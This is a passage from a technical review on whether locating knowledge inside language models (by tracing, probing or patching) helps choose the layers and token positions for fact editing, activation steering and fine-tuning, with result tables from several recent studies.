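One recent result looks more favourable to choosing layers by tracing. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing the traced layers scored 75.0 on a test of fine-grained generalisation, against 70.9 for editing the last three layers. But the last layers are a weak baseline, given how badly ROME did in the last layers of GPT-J, and editing the traced layers was slightly worse at keeping closely related knowledge unchanged.

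### Positions are less interchangeable than layers

Hase and colleagues compared layers rather than token positions. For each layer they used the largest tracing effect at any token, and using only the effect at the subject's last token gave the same result. They accept that ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than elsewhere, but note that a fact-by-fact comparison would be stronger evidence that tracing predicts which position works best.

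Park and Jo compared positions directly, but only on average. The table shows how often, in per cent, three more masked diffusion models gave the new answer after an edit.

| Model | First token of the subject | Last token of the subject | Next token | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 68 | 95 | 41 | 52 |
| DiffuLLaMA | 65 | 96 | 33 | 0 |
| DiffuGPT-m | 62 | 91 | 65 | 25 |

The last token of the subject is clearly the best place to edit in all three models. These models have no causal mask, so the first token of a name can also depend on the whole name, and the mask can't be the only reason the last token does better. Tracing reliably identified the subject, but less reliably the best token within it. In DiffuGPT-m, the tracing effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, where edits succeeded only 62 per cent of the time.

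It makes sense that positions matter more than layers here. A change at one position carries directly to later layers at that position, but it reaches other positions only if attention picks it out from the rest of the prompt.

### Trained edits and averaged vectors

How much it helps to know where information sits may also depend on how the edit is made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by editing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. They chose the heads using probes trained to predict from a head's output whether an answer is true. When they steered with the average difference in activations between true and false answers, editing these heads worked far better than editing random ones.

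Then they trained the edits instead. Each edit was a rank-1 change that could write only to the chosen heads, and training made true answers more probable and false ones less so. Editing the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as the same kind of training across the whole model, but editing random sets of 16 often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five matched the whole-model result, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

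Wang and Veitch restricted only the edit's direction to the chosen heads. Its strength, which varies with the input as in any rank-1 LoRA, could depend on every head in the layer. An edit at a random head may work well because it uses information from the other heads. Even so, the success of a trained edit at one place is poor evidence that the behaviour is located there.

A steering vector made by averaging activation differences depends more on its location, because it is computed from the activations there. If a head's activations hardly differ between true and false answers, the average is mostly noise. This may explain why simple measurements help in choosing layers for such vectors. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) scores each layer by how well its activations separate two kinds of example. Steering at the top-scoring layer gave a median of 83 per cent of the best layer's improvement,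 and the best of the top three gave 97 per cent, with 15 test runs instead of 110. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that effective layers tend to be those where the activation differences between paired prompts, measured at the final prompt token, point in a consistent direction.

The layer where a probe reads a concept most accurately can be a poor place to steer. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which steers emotions in three multimodal models, the best layer for reading ranged from 29 to 100 per cent of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering was always between 48 and 74 per cent. The paper proposes that a good layer for steering needs both a clear representation of the concept and enough later layers to act on it. That rules out the last layer, however well a probe works there. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the best layer for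 steering in one model was nine layers later than it predicted.

An edit at a single layer can also fade before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's direction at one well-chosen layer had no effect on behaviour, because the change was visible at that layer but faded within a few more. Steering over a range of layers produced a change that lasted to the output.

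### Changing the answer without recreating the activation

If an edit worked by putting the model into the state it normally uses for a task, copying that state should work at least as well. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which Todd, Li and colleagues built by averaging the outputs of attention heads.

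Each prompt contained ten worked examples, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. A shuffled version paired the example words with the wrong answers. Shih and colleagues ran the model on the shuffled prompt and tried to restore the right answer by changing only the activation at the final prompt token. The Qwen task was turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and the Llama task was translating words into Spanish. They chose the tasks and layers because steering worked well there.

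The table shows how much each change raised the right answer's log-probability relative to an alternative. The first row is the reference, with a value of 1.

| Change at the final prompt token | Qwen, layer 7 | Llama, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the correct prompt, at this layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Activation from the correct prompt, at this layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
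| Steering vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Copying the natural activation at one layer produced less than 2 per cent of the reference effect. One steering vector produced 54 per cent, but it was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts at that layer. The other produced 82 per cent and was 26 times as long as that difference.

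The reference is very hard to match because it includes the last layer at the token that produces the prediction. The first row therefore reproduces the correct prompt's answer and shows the total effect of having correct examples. The other rows show how much of that effect a change at one early layer can achieve.

The natural activation probably fails because the final token has gathered little information about the task by layer 7 or 8. Later layers still attend to the shuffled examples, which adds evidence for the wrong pairing. A steering vector can work without correcting any of this, because the answer depends only on which token gets the higher score, and many different activations can produce the same answer. If later layers turn the vector into even a slight preference for the right answer, it will succeed when made large enough.

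The Qwen figures fit this account closely. The natural-sized vector had an effect of 0.007, and 77 times that is 0.54, almost exactly the effect at full strength. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.44, about half of what Shih and colleagues measured, so the effect grew faster than the vector's length.

The direction of the added vector mattered much more in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, scaling the natural difference between the prompts to the length of the steering vector had almost no benefit, so the steering vector was not just an exaggerated version of that difference. In Qwen, the scaled difference and a vector for a different task both did slightly better than the intended vector (0.61 to 0.67), though a random direction reached only 0.18.

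Hendel, Geva and Globerson had succeeded in patching a task into a prompt from a single position, which seems to contradict these results. But their receiving prompt contained no examples, so nothing in it pointed to a different answer. Shih and colleagues tested the natural activation only at the layer that suited steering, and a later layer might have worked better.

They also describe a successful edit of natural size. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to track the state of a small puzzle and write it down after every move. Then they changed the activation at the token that recorded the current state, without changing the token itself, by adding the average difference between two states. In two versions of the puzzle, the model computed its next step from the edited state 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for similar edits in random directions. When they changed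 the next move, the result changed to match. Here the state's location was a good guide to where to edit, because training had taught the model to store the state at that token and read it from there.

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, found mixed results when they edited models that ask needless questions, such as "Which draft do you mean?" when there is only one. In all five models suitable for the test, changing the activation's coordinate along one direction at the final prompt token turned 72 to 100 per cent of these questions into correct actions. Edits along random directions changed at most one case in 74. To achieve the high rates, however, the edit had to move the coordinate past its average value in cases where the model acts correctly. Moving it only to that average fixed 12 to 20 per cent of the errors in four of the models and 75 per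 cent in the fifth.

The same four models also had an accurate internal representation of whether the request was ambiguous. Zavattari and colleagues could read it with a probe even when the model asked a needless question, but changing the representation did not affect the decision.

### Fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens

These experiments edit activations, so they can't show where a fine-tuned model's new weights take effect. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) instead processes a prompt one token at a time, using the fine-tuned model's weights at some tokens and the original model's at the rest. Later tokens attend to the cached keys and values regardless of which weights produced them. In terms of the adapter triple, the change covers every layer, and only the position set varies.

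Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. The test prompts had the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most probable next tokens.

Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last prompt token recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them at every token except these gave near-zero accuracy, about the same as the original model's.

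At the name, the new weights add information about the actor to the residual stream, which later tokens can use. At the last token, they recall the answer just before the model outputs it, even if the original weights processed the name. Using the new weights at either position alone can be enough, depending on the model and the wording. Recall at the last token was stronger in Gemma and Llama, while adding information at the name was strongest in GPT-2 XL. In Gemma and Llama, most of the recall came from the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers and the matrices that write attention's output to the residual stream.

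In the first prompt, the two places are also the beginning and end of the text, where *ReFT* edits. Another prompt, "Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt?", has the name in the middle and ends with "An actor named". The results were similar, so the name matters rather than its place in the prompt. Editing only the first two and last two tokens in this prompt would miss the name, although it could still affect the recall step.

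The pattern was much the same with less artificial data. After Gemma was trained on Wikipedia articles about 20 recent films, the name and the last token again recovered nearly all of the effect together, but each was weaker alone.

This is good evidence that the effects of fine-tuning can be concentrated at a few positions, at least for facts whose answer is a single name. It is especially convincing because the models were trained with the new weights active everywhere, which usually makes a later restriction more harmful. The near-zero result for the other tokens is weaker evidence, because training restricted to "movie", for example, might teach the model to collect information about the actor at that token and pass it on.

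### Training only the located part

Locations found before training may also be out of date by the end. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to track which connections mattered for a task while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The important connections shifted considerably, even for tasks the models could already do well, and those in attention shifted much more than those in the MLPs. Freezing everything outside the original locations can therefore block parts that the model would otherwise have come to use. Chen and colleagues conclude that locating first seems to help mainly with factual knowledge, which depends more on MLPs.

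Zavattari and colleagues compared both kinds of training on their needless-question problem. They already knew which layers controlled the decision, because editing one token there had fixed most of the errors. Yet a LoRA restricted to those layers was reliably better than ordinary training on the same corrections in only one of the five models. Ordinary training was better in three others, and the result varied between runs in the fifth. They had written down a simple geometric rule to predict which models would benefit, but it failed on the first new model family, and a revised rule also failed.
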